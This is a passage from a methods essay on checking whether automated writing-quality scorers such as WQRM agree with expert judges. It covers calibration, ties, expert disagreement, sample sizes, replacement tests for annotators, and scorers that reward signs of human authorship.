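Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, without assuming a formula for its shape. It sorts the pairs by gap, and wherever agreement falls from one group to the next, it merges the groups and averages them. For example, agreement rates of 55%, 64%, 60% and 80% in four equal groups become 55%, 62%, 62% and 80%. This works better than Platt scaling when there are many judgements and the bins show a plateau or a sudden jump. With few judgements, it turns chance variation into steps, so a curve with one or two parameters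 is safer.

Isotonic regression can't be evidence that agreement never falls as the score gap grows, because it removes every fall by design. To test this, the researcher has to check the bins before the regression merges them.

### Expected calibration error

Once each pair has a predicted probability, a researcher can check the predictions directly. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the pairs by predicted probability, takes the difference between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of pairs:

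ECE = sum over groups of (pairs in group / all pairs) × |observed rate − average prediction|

An invented example with 200 pairs:

| Pairs | Average prediction | Experts who agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 60 | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| 40 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5, or 3.7 percentage points. Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, on the held-out half of their data. WildReward's result is good, but it covers answers about maths, code and safety as well as chat, so we can't assume it holds for expert judgements of prose.

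A low ECE doesn't show that the score gaps are informative. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' test, experts agreed with WQRM 66% of the time overall, so predicting 66% for every pair, whatever its gap, would give an ECE close to zero on similar pairs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the expert agreed, 0 if not), so lower is better, and using informative gaps can lower it. Predicting 66% for every pair gives 0.224, while correctly predicting 55% for half of the pairs and 77% for the other half gives 0.212.

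ECE can also miss errors that cancel out. If experts agree with the scorer on 85% of fiction pairs and 55% of marketing pairs at the same score gap, a prediction of 70% has no calibration error on an equal mix of the two, even though it is 15 points too low for fiction and 15 points too high for marketing.

None of these measures shows whether scores are comparable across instructions. Peng and colleagues tested that separately on 948 chatbot answers by calculating how often an answer that pleased its user outscored one that displeased a different user. WildReward did much better than scorers trained on choices, as expected, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of each instruction's scores.

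### Ties

Trained scorers rarely give two texts exactly the same score, but experts often do. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, experts gave equal scores to as many as 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

The usual solution is to drop pairs where experts see no difference, as Jin and colleagues do, but this can overstate how well a scorer agrees with experts. Suppose 20 experts each judge a pair with a gap above 3. Twelve prefer the higher-scoring text, three prefer the other and five see no difference. Agreement is 80% without the ties and 72.5% if each tie counts as half a choice for each text. The second figure is fairer, because a tie at a large gap is evidence against the scorer. Logistic regression can treat ties in the same way.

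When the scorer produces the tie, Chakrabarty and colleagues pick a winner at random, which is fair on average.

Deutsch and colleagues prefer to count a tie as a third possible answer, so that a scorer gets credit for correctly predicting that two texts are equal. They illustrate the difference with six translations that experts scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which assigns different scores to the six pairs that experts tied. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, but accuracy with ties is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

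Trained scorers almost never predict exact ties, so each scorer is also given a cut-off, and any smaller gap counts as a tie. The cut-off is the value that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. Under this system, guessing no longer averages 50%. On the English-German data, calling every pair a tie was right 53.4% of the time, and the best scorer reached only 60.5%.

### The precedent in machine translation

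Translation researchers have long compared systems by their average score on a test set, and had only rules of thumb for how large a difference matters. Kocmi and colleagues replaced these with measurements. They collected 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had also evaluated, calculated the difference in average score for each pair, and recorded how often people ranked the two systems the same way. They then fitted a curve and read off the difference needed for each level of agreement. Two of their measures are BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and CometKiwi, a trained scorer that needs no human translation:

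| Agreement with people | BLEU difference | CometKiwi difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

*MT-Thresholds*, a small program based on this work, does the conversion automatically. A difference of 1 BLEU point, for example, corresponds to 64% agreement.

The curve is a logistic one multiplied by a ceiling, so that an unreliable measure can level off below 100%. This has an awkward side effect. The published BLEU thresholds imply a ceiling of about 89%, and the formula then gives half of that, less than 45%, when two systems have equal scores. The true rate there should be 50%. A curve with ceiling c that starts in the right place is

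P = (1 − c) + (2c − 1) / (1 + exp(−a × gap))

The fitted curve also differs from the binned data in places. Agreement reached 80% at a BLEU difference of about 3.5 points in the binned data, but at 2.34 points on the curve.

How closely the systems are related matters even more. A 2-point BLEU difference meant about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% when different teams had built them. CometKiwi was much less affected. The WQRM test used drafts and edited versions of them, so agreement on unrelated stories may be lower than its curve shows.

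Kocmi and colleagues lacked the data to check whether a given score difference means the same among poor systems as among good ones. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) found that the accuracy of the measures depends on translation quality. For English to German, the measures were least accurate on poor translations and improved almost steadily as the translations got better.

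Later work has also changed how researchers judge the measures themselves. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which the main annual competition for translation metrics adopted that year. For each pair of systems, they calculate a p-value from the human judgements and another from the metric. A value near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that they are level. The metric's score for the pair is

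1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

and the final result is the average over all pairs. If people find two systems level (0.5) and the metric strongly favours one (0.01), it earns 0.51 where ordinary accuracy might have given it full marks. This penalises false confidence, but a p-value also depends on the number of texts. Kocmi and colleagues showed that a larger test set lowers the p-value while the score difference stays about the same, so soft pairwise accuracy doesn't measure preference strength as such.

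For single translations, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) correlates differences between metric scores with differences between expert scores, which is closer to the test of score gaps described here.

### From single pairs to averages

A given score gap is stronger evidence when it separates averages over many texts than when it separates two single texts, so a curve fitted to single pairs doesn't apply directly to averages. Suppose one writer's stories score 0.5 WQRM points higher on average than another's on the same instructions. On the rough curve above, an expert who compares one story from each will prefer the first writer's about 55% of the time. Over 400 independent comparisons, the first writer should win about 220, and the chance of winning more than half is 98%.

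Translation scores show the same contrast. For the trained scorer COMET-22, Deutsch and colleagues found that a gap of up to 0.11 between two single translations was best treated as a tie. In the data of Kocmi and colleagues, a difference of about 0.006 between two systems' average scores was enough for 80% agreement with people. The two thresholds are defined differently, but the first is nearly 20 times as large as the second.

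The 98% figure is based on the assumption that the scorer's errors cancel out. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) separates the errors that more data would remove from those that would remain. BLEU disagreed with human judgements on 14.1% of 1,324 pairs of translation systems. With unlimited test texts and noise-free human judgements, it would still have been wrong on 12.7%. For ROUGE on summaries, the error rate would have fallen only from 29.6% to 29.4%. Similarly, scoring more stories would not remove any bias WQRM has towards the first writer.

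The differences between averages can also be small. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), the average scores of nine translation systems spanned about 3–6% of the scale on measures that use no human translation, compared with 12% for human ratings. Small fluctuations could therefore change the ranking.

Researchers have to fit a separate curve to averages to learn what a difference between averages means. Each pair of systems or writers then gives only one data point, however many texts they wrote. Translation researchers had thousands of such pairs, while a typical study of writing quality compares a handful of models and groups of authors.

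## How many experts and how many pairs are enough?

A typical study can afford a few hundred expert judgements. How informative they are depends on how often the experts disagree and how the judgements are spread across texts and experts.

### Disagreement sets a ceiling

Suppose two experts agree on 70% of pairs. If every pair is equally clear, each expert picks the more popular text with the same probability p. Two experts agree if both pick it or both pick the other one:

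p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.70 − 1)) / 2 = 0.82

The best possible scorer, which always gives the higher score to the text that more experts prefer, will match an individual expert on about 82% of pairs.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are clearer than others. Suppose 40% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the experts split evenly on the rest. Two experts still agree on 70% of pairs (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but the best scorer now matches an expert on only 70% too. This case and the one where all pairs are equally clear are the two extremes, so the ceiling lies between 70% and 82%. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the ceiling is between 71% and 82%, and the automated grader's 66% was 5 to 16 points below it.

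Three judgements per pair can't narrow this range, because in both of the 70% cases above, three experts are unanimous on 55% of pairs and split two to one on the other 45%. Four experts would split evenly on 13.5% of pairs if all pairs were equally clear, and on 22.5% in the mixed case. A study of about 100 pairs can detect that difference.

Experts also change their minds. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by a single point. The reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny. Still, showing each expert a few pairs twice takes little effort, and a scorer can hardly be expected to predict an expert's choices better than the expert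 can repeat them.

### Majority votes raise the figure

As with WQRM, a scorer usually agrees more with the majority of three experts than with single experts. At 80% individual agreement, the chance that at least two of three independent experts side with the scorer is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.90

| Agreement with one expert | With a majority of three | With a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
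| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |

The scorer is the same in every column. The increase depends on the experts making their errors independently. If they all agree with the scorer on the same 80% of pairs and all disagree with it on the others, its agreement with the majority is also 80%.

A researcher should therefore never compare one scorer's agreement with the expert majority to another scorer's agreement with individual experts, or to the rate at which individual experts agree with each other. Suppose a scorer matches the majority of three experts on 78% of pairs, and any two experts agree on 70%. If all pairs are equally clear, a fourth expert would match that majority on 76% of pairs, so the scorer's advantage over an expert is two points, not the eight points that comparing 78% with 70% would suggest.

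### How many pairs each bin needs

For n independent pairs with an agreement rate of p, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 70% agreement, this gives:

| Independent pairs in the bin | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

Fifty pairs per bin are enough to show a large rise in agreement. If agreement is 55% in one bin and 80% in another, the difference is 25 points, give or take 18. For a smaller rise, from 65% to 75%, a study needs about 330 pairs in each bin to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A plot with five bins of 50 pairs each will often show a dip somewhere even if the true agreement rate rises steadily.

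A fitted curve needs fewer pairs because every pair helps estimate the same slope, but the pairs must cover a wide range of gaps. If a scorer's true slope is 0.43 log-odds per point, roughly WQRM's figure, 200 independent pairs spread evenly over gaps from 0 to 4 give a 95% interval of about ±0.15 for the slope. If all 200 pairs have gaps below 1, the interval is about ±0.49, and the study can't rule out that the score gaps are uninformative.

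Randomly chosen pairs mostly have small gaps, so it is better to score a large pool of texts first, then draw the same number of pairs from each range of gaps. The overall agreement rate then needs reweighting to match the mix of gaps in the pool. If agreement is 55%, 65% and 80% for small, medium and large gaps, an even sample averages 67%. In a pool where 70% of gaps are small, 20% medium and 10% large, the true rate is about 60%.

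Researchers can also balance a sample by the kind of item. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had financial experts grade about 100 search queries that a model had rewritten. They chose the sample to include rewrites that changed the question and rewrites that copied it, as well as searches that found the answer and searches that missed it. They then used the grades to check an automated rubric before training on it. The rubric's criteria came from the experts' comments on those same queries, so a fresh sample would have been a stricter test.

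### More pairs or more judges?

The interval formula assumes that judgements are independent. When three experts judge the same pair, their judgements aren't independent, because they all react to the same two texts.

Suppose each expert sides with the scorer on 70% of pairs and any two experts agree on 70%. The two disagree on 30% of pairs, so each sides with the scorer alone on 15%, and both side with it on the remaining 55%. If their judgements were independent, that figure would be 49%. The correlation between them is (0.55 − 0.49) / (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.29. With m judgements per pair and a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judgements is

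total judgements / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A budget of 300 judgements then gives:

| Design | Equivalent independent judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs, 1 expert each | 300 | ±5 points |
| 100 pairs, 3 experts each | 191 | ±6.5 points |
| 30 pairs, 10 experts each | 84 | ±10 points |

For estimating the agreement rate, more pairs are better than more judgements per pair. But with only one expert per pair, researchers can't measure disagreement among experts or work out the ceiling on agreement. A reasonable compromise is to give most pairs to one expert each and a shared subset to several.

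Very small panels leave wide margins of error. For *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) hired three annotators to compare 20 pairs of stories. With the correlation assumed above, their 60 judgements on each question would give an interval of about ±15 points at 70% agreement. A panel this size can reveal a strong preference for one kind of story, but 20 pairs are too few to divide into bins. Each annotator received $150, or $7.50 per pair, so 300 judgements at that rate would cost $2,250.

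Pairs from one ranking overlap too. If an expert strongly dislikes one of three stories, that dislike decides two of the three pairs.

A study also needs enough different experts, however many pairs each one reads. Lin and colleagues found that an unadapted language model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another only 2% of the time. Suppose experts' true rates of agreement with a scorer have a standard deviation of 8 points. The average for three experts would then estimate the average for experts in general to within about 9 points either way, even if each expert judged thousands of pairs. With nine experts, the number who tested WQRM, this margin falls to about 5 points.

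A written account of how experts decide may not be a good substitute for extra judges. Lin and colleagues asked their experts for the criteria they used, then added these to the background information that a model received about each expert. The model's accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for one. The researchers tested only one small model, and they collected the criteria after the original scoring, so the experts may have been rationalising earlier decisions.

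### Intervals for overlapping judgements

Resampling gives an interval that accounts for overlap in the data without needing a formula for it. The researcher draws items at random from the study, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping all the judgements of each item together. The researcher repeats this a thousand or more times, recalculates the agreement rate or slope each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. An item must include everything that overlaps, so if several pairs share texts written for one instruction, the whole group is drawn together.

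Resampling only the items keeps the same judges in every sample, so the interval applies to new texts judged by this panel. It doesn't include the uncertainty about how results would differ with other experts. Resampling the judges too would help if there were a dozen or more, but three are too few.

The alternative is a regression with a term for each judge:

log-odds that judge j chooses A = (a + u_j) × gap

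Here a is the average slope and u_j is the difference between judge j's slope and that average. The model treats the judges as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much their slopes vary. If A is always the human text and B the machine text, the model also needs a separate constant for each judge, since some judges may favour human prose at every gap size.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses regressions of this kind to analyse 8,618 ratings that 26 professional writers gave to short expressions. The regressions include a separate constant for each writer, because some writers call expressions creative more readily than others, and one for each source passage. Without these constants, the effect of a few generous judges or one unusually rich passage can be mistaken for a general pattern.

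### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a direct test of whether a scorer can replace an expert, based on leaving out one person at a time. The test was designed for prompted language models, but it works for a trained scorer if the researcher turns each score gap into a choice.

Suppose three writers judge 100 pairs. The researcher holds out the first writer and checks, for each pair, whether that writer or the scorer agrees with more of the other two. Suppose they tie on 65 pairs, the writer does better on 20 and the scorer does better on 15. Ties count for both, so the writer is at least as good on 85% of pairs and the scorer on 80%.

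Calderon and colleagues allow the scorer to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper. They recommend a margin of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The scorer's shortfall here is 0.05. A t-test on the 100 pairs rejects a shortfall of 0.2 or more (p = 0.006), so the scorer wins against this writer. The researcher repeats the comparison for the other two writers and corrects for multiple tests. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of the writers.

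They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where three experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Of the tasks in the collection, this one most resembles choosing the better of two texts.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin. Nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset at margins below 0.05, and nearly every model passed at margins above 0.3. Setting the widest margin for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money on labels. It is harder to defend when the scores are a study's main measurement, because an expert's higher fee doesn't make a scorer's errors less harmful.

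Calderon and colleagues also proved that, when the labels are choices, the ideal judge under this test always predicts the majority vote. A scorer can therefore pass while ignoring a consistent minority taste. Because the test uses only the scorer's choice, it can't show whether larger score gaps go with stronger preferences unless the researcher runs it separately within each range of gaps.

### What later work found

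The test is less reliable when the human judges are poor. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a language model won all three comparisons on 58 items that the human annotators had labelled inconsistently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with one another, but that is a low standard. Calderon and colleagues had warned about weak annotators and advised researchers to always report human agreement.

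Calderon and colleagues' method also needs many judgements from each person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study in which 288 annotators rated ten pairs each. Ten pairs were too few to compare the model reliably with any one annotator, so the share of annotators whom the model beat was uninformative. The study instead reported how often the model did at least as well as the held-out annotator, averaged over all annotators.

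*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes all three inventors of the original test, presents a replacement test for such data. The procedure resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and swaps one of them for the model's label. It then compares agreement between the mixed and all-human panels using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By default, the model may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. If the all-human panels score 0.4, their disagreement is 0.6. The mixed panels' disagreement may then be as high as 0.66, which is a score of 0.34.

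In simulations where it was known which annotators were more accurate, the new test accepted better models more often than the old one did, at the same rate of false acceptance. It accepted 88% of the models that were better than the humans with 100 items and 98% with 200, while accepting fewer than 5% of the worse ones. On 20 real datasets, 18 language models passed in only 47% of cases, even with the best prompt for each model and dataset. The dataset mattered more than the model or prompt.

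Random labels began to pass the test when human agreement fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. For choices between two equally likely options, that means two experts agree on about 60% of pairs. The test also can't detect errors that the scorer shares with the humans. If an expert panel and a scorer both overrate long sentences, the scorer will look like an excellent substitute.

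An alternative method tests whether the model is indistinguishable from a person. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaces each annotator in turn with a model and tests whether the group's agreement stays within a narrow band. The model passed on film ratings but not on political fact-checks. A model that makes the group more consistent can fail this test, which is reasonable when a study is about the variety of human taste. But if the test were used on a quality scorer, it could reject a model for being closer to the consensus than a typical expert is.

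### Who counts as an expert?

Crowd workers are cheaper than professional writers, so a study could recruit many more of them. That only helps if the two groups have the same preferences, and some evidence suggests they don't.

Saakyan and colleagues had a prompted language model count two kinds of expression in each text, ones that seemed original and ones that seemed out of place in context. They then tested whether differences in these counts predicted which text people preferred, using 450 expert comparisons and 450 crowd comparisons. A negative coefficient means that people avoided texts with more such expressions:

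| Count by the prompted judge | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Original expressions | 0.63 (p = 0.014) | 0.21 (p = 0.054) |
| Out-of-place expressions | −0.05 (p = 0.832) | −0.26 (p = 0.020) |

The count of out-of-place expressions predicted crowd choices but not expert choices. A researcher who validated this count on a crowd would wrongly conclude that it tracks expert taste. However, the expert estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.4 that includes the crowd's value. The two groups also read different material, since the experts compared human and machine imitations of famous authors while the crowd compared the output of two language models. The prompted judge was poor at finding the out-of-place expressions that writers had marked. The result is a good reason to test scorers on experts, but it doesn't establish how far the two groups differ.

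Evidence from other kinds of labelling supports this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the human coders of 14 published papers. The crowd workers' agreement with the coders averaged 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.33 for the language models, and was lower in 11 of the 14 papers. A crowd panel could therefore reject a model that agrees with trained coders more than the crowd does.

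Low agreement with a crowd is also hard to interpret. Fein and colleagues used their scorer to pick the best and worst of many machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed these pairs to 46 crowd workers. The workers chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. The scorer may be poor at judging such stories, or the workers may have chosen almost at random. If two workers agreed on only 55% of pairs, even a perfect scorer would match a single worker on at most 66% of them.

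When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that person's labels as correct and testing whether the model or a group of non-experts comes closer to them. This test shows whether the model matches the expert better than the non-experts do, but it can't separate skill from the expert's personal taste. Weak non-experts also make the test easy to pass.

Qualifications alone don't guarantee that experts agree. Fein and colleagues cite classic psychological research in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking creative prose and poetry. Saakyan and colleagues recruited graduates of leading writing programmes and published writers, and trained each of them on at least one passage, but the writers' agreement was only slightly higher than random marking would produce. It was 0.78 on which expressions were original and 0.72 on which were out of place, using a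 version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. The writers marked only about 7% of expressions as original and 8% as out of place. Writers marking expressions at random at those rates would score about 0.74 and 0.71, because they would leave most of the same expressions unmarked.

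## Has the scorer learned quality, or the marks of its training data?

A scorer can agree with experts because it has learned a dataset cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of quality, such as length, formatting or signs of who wrote the text. Scores based on a cue match expert judgement wherever the cue is correlated with quality, so a test on texts like the training data won't reveal that the scorer relies on it. The errors appear when a researcher scores texts in which the cue no longer predicts quality.

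### How training teaches a cue

In each of WQRM's 1,000 training pairs, the better text is the one a professional writer edited. The model can therefore lower its training loss by recognising good prose, but also by recognising signs of human writing.

Training gives more weight to whichever signal is more reliable. Suppose a scorer can pick the edited version 80% of the time from quality alone and 95% of the time from signs of human writing alone. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.50 using only quality and 0.20 using only the human signs. If the two signals err independently, the best combination weights each by its log-odds, which is 1.39 for quality and 2.94 for the human signs. When this scorer compares a machine text with a worse human one, the machine text leads by 1.39 points on quality but trails by 2.94 on the human signs, so the human text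 scores about 1.6 points higher despite being worse.

WQRM's case is less clear-cut. It also learned from ratings, which vary among the drafts and among the edited versions, so signs of human writing can't fully predict them. Many marks of machine prose are also faults. When an editor cuts a cliché, the paragraph becomes both better and less machine-like, so it would be odd to treat the cliché as only a sign of machine writing. It would be a problem if WQRM rewarded signs of human writing that don't make a text better.

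Cues also arise when developers take the better and worse answers from different language models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which a larger Qwen3 model supplied the better answer and a much smaller one the worse answer. A rule that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the better one in about 82% of these pairs, compared with only 55% in a preference dataset for the OLMo 2 models. A simple classifier could also separate some models' answers by formatting features such as bold text, without using length.

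### WQRM's accuracy by dataset

Chakrabarty and colleagues used five sets of pairs to test WQRM and Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram's makers didn't design it to judge quality, so its accuracy is a guide to how well authorship alone predicts the labels.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Distinct pairs | WQRM | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Award-winning authors and machine imitations | 560 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
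| Art or Artifice | New Yorker stories and machine stories | 72 | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP-test | Machine-written paragraphs and edited versions | 603 | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and student imitations | 150 | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Machine texts, judged by a crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% |

WQRM's headline figure of 74.3% is the unweighted mean of these five results, so the 72 pairs in Art or Artifice count as much as the 1,959 in LM Arena. Pooling all 4,729 entries in the benchmark gives 70%. Without the duplicate entries for pairs listed in both orders, WQRM's accuracy is 64%. Pangram's headline figure of 65.0% falls to 59% on the same basis.

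The near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror is weak evidence that the scorer has learned quality. Nobody judged those pairs, and the published author's text is always labelled better. A program that only detects machine text therefore does just as well, and even an excellent machine paragraph would count as worse. Cues in the text can also lead a model to prefer machine text. GPT-4o, prompted to pick the better text, chose the machine version in more than nine out of ten pairs.

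People wrote both texts in each Style Mimic pair, so a scorer can't succeed by telling human writing from machine writing. But the labels also assume that the famous author always writes better than the student. WQRM picked the famous author in 67.3% of the 150 pairs (95% interval roughly 60–75%). A version of WQRM trained only on ratings did so in 59.3%.

In Art or Artifice, experts ranked sets of four stories, one written by a human and three by machines, so three of the six pairs in each set include the human story. Pangram got nearly all of those pairs right and was no better than chance on the rest. If WQRM got every pair with a human story right, its overall accuracy of 80.6% implies about 61% on the pairs of machine stories. There are only 36 such pairs, too few to distinguish 61% from chance.

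WQRM's 51.0% on LM Arena is no better than chance. A scorer that relied on telling human from machine writing would get the same result, since machines wrote every text. But the labels came from a crowd, whose taste may differ from that of professional writers, and no system in the comparison reached 60%.

WQRM does better against Pangram on LAMP-test, where professional writers ranked the versions and WQRM was 16 points more accurate. Some of those versions contain human edits, and WQRM may have learned to spot traces of editing that Pangram misses. A separate result for pairs without human edits would settle this. On the four datasets other than Synthetic Mirror, WQRM averages 68% and Pangram 56%, so WQRM must use some information that Pangram doesn't.

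### Random human fragments

Pham and colleagues found the most striking evidence of a cue while studying stories they call Frankentexts. They gave a language model a writing prompt and at least 1,500 random paragraphs from human-written books. The model had to assemble a story with about 90% of its text copied word for word from the books. WQRM scored these stories above ordinary machine-written ones.

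To find out why, Pham and colleagues joined random human fragments together with no connecting text. The results made no sense as stories, but WQRM gave them an average of 8.494, higher than any score for the Frankentexts or the ordinary machine stories. Pham and colleagues suspected that WQRM rewards prose for seeming human, even if it is incoherent or ungrammatical, and decided not to use it as a metric.

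Either a preference for human prose or an inability to detect incoherence would explain the result. WQRM was trained on paragraphs that were each on a single subject, so it had little chance to learn that unrelated passages make a bad story. The usual way of scoring long texts makes this worse. A copy of WQRM's model card on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts AI models, advises users to score each paragraph separately and average the results. Rearranging a story's paragraphs, or replacing them with unrelated ones that score equally well, then leaves its score unchanged.

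The choice of fragments may also have raised the average. Pham and colleagues had filtered the paragraphs for their stories with the ratings-only version of WQRM, keeping only those that scored at least 7.5. If the random fragments came from the same filtered pool, an average of about 8.5 is unsurprising.

WQRM would be unsuitable for judging stitched stories under any of these explanations, so rejecting it was reasonable. But only a preference for human prose would bias a comparison between ordinary human and machine stories. Repeating the test with unfiltered human fragments and with machine fragments would distinguish between the explanations.

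Another result from the same study suggests the opposite. Pham and colleagues took the passages that one model had copied into its Frankentexts and joined them without the connecting text. The utility score, which combines novelty and quality, fell from 9.27 to 0.60, compared with 6.41 for ordinary machine stories. Novelty barely changed, so the quality part must have fallen sharply. Pham and colleagues say that part comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model. If so, WQRM gave these disjointed texts very low scores, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.494. This is possibly because cutting the connecting text left broken sentences, which are easier to detect than a change of subject.

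They also rejected Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, for what looked like the opposite bias, because it scored human stories from a Reddit forum below those of every language model. However, a Skywork model in Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark chose the human text in 90.3% of Synthetic Mirror pairs. Those texts were by award-winning authors, who were probably more skilled than the Reddit writers. A difference between average human and machine scores is not enough to show that a model is responding to a cue rather than to quality unless experts have judged the same texts.

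### Training on assigned scores

Chakrabarty and colleagues thought WQRM couldn't fully reward excellent human prose because it had been trained only on machine-written paragraphs and edited versions of them, so they later retrained it. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all labelled 10.0, and 80 by student writers who had published in literary magazines, all labelled 7.5, halfway between average and best. They based these labels on who wrote each paragraph rather than on anyone's rating of it.

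The retrained scorer gave passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while passages that language models wrote from brief prompts had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the scorer generalises, because it had trained on work by only five such authors. But those five authors are also in the collection that the test passages came from, and the high scores have a simpler explanation.

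Every wholly human paragraph in the training data had a label of 7.5 or 10.0, and the 180 labels average 8.9. A scorer that could recognise human prose but not tell good from bad within it would minimise its squared error by giving all of it about 8.9. The award-winning authors' median score was 8.9, and the median for students who imitated them was 8.6. The two groups' scores therefore differ by only about 0.3 points, while their training labels differ by 2.5.

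The scores depend on more than authorship, since the newest language models reached medians of around 7.0 when the prompt supplied 150–200 words of detail. But the score gap between authors and language models is weak evidence about quality, because the scorer learned that gap from the added labels. WQRM users should check whether they have the original or the retrained version.

### Evidence that WQRM measures more than authorship

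Saakyan and colleagues compared WQRM scores with professional writers' close readings of 50 New Yorker passages and 50 machine-written counterparts. With each extra WQRM point for a passage, the odds that writers judged an expression in it creative rose by a factor of 1.30, and the odds that they judged it to fit its context rose by a factor of 1.33. If writers found 5% of the expressions in one passage creative, they would be expected to find about 6.4% creative in a passage that scored one point higher. Pangram's scores had no statistically significant relationship with either judgement.

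The two analyses used different texts, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that WQRM measures quality and not authorship. The WQRM analysis of creativity pooled 15,725 judgements of human and machine passages, with no term for who wrote them. The Pangram analysis used 7,430 judgements, apparently of human passages alone, since Pangram gave every machine passage a score of 100%. It therefore tested whether human passages that look slightly machine-like are less creative, not whether authorship predicts creativity.

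Authorship predicts creativity in these data. The odds that an expression was creative were 0.50 times as high in passages by OLMo, an open language model, as in human passages, and 0.59 times as high in passages by its successor, OLMo 2. On average, the log-odds were 0.61 higher for human passages. If human passages scored 2.3 points higher than machine ones, a scorer that detected only authorship would produce an odds ratio of 1.30, the same as WQRM's.

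The result for context is a little harder to explain by a preference for human prose. Writers found that the older OLMo's expressions fitted their context less often than human expressions did, but that OLMo 2's fitted slightly more often. A scorer that simply favoured human prose would wrongly place OLMo 2 below the human writers. Adding authorship to the regression, or repeating it on human passages alone, would show how much of either result remains once authorship is accounted for.

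Studies of more similar texts help answer this question. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that WQRM scores tended to be lower when annotators had marked more problems in a text. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.48 for news and 0.19 for MS MARCO, a question-answering collection. The rankings that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected from nine professional writers are better evidence, because language models wrote and edited every text the writers ranked, so WQRM couldn't have favoured any of them for being human-written. The writers still agreed with WQRM more often as the score gap widened. The models that edited the drafts had learned from human edits, so WQRM may have rewarded a resemblance to those edits, but the writers evidently liked that resemblance too.

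WQRM is therefore probably modestly sensitive to quality, but also gives a bonus to human prose. Its score gaps are most trustworthy between machine-written paragraphs like those in its training data. For two human texts, the main evidence is a single dataset with assumed labels. Between a human text and a machine-written one, part of the gap may be unrelated to quality, and these results don't show how much.

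### Compare texts from a single source

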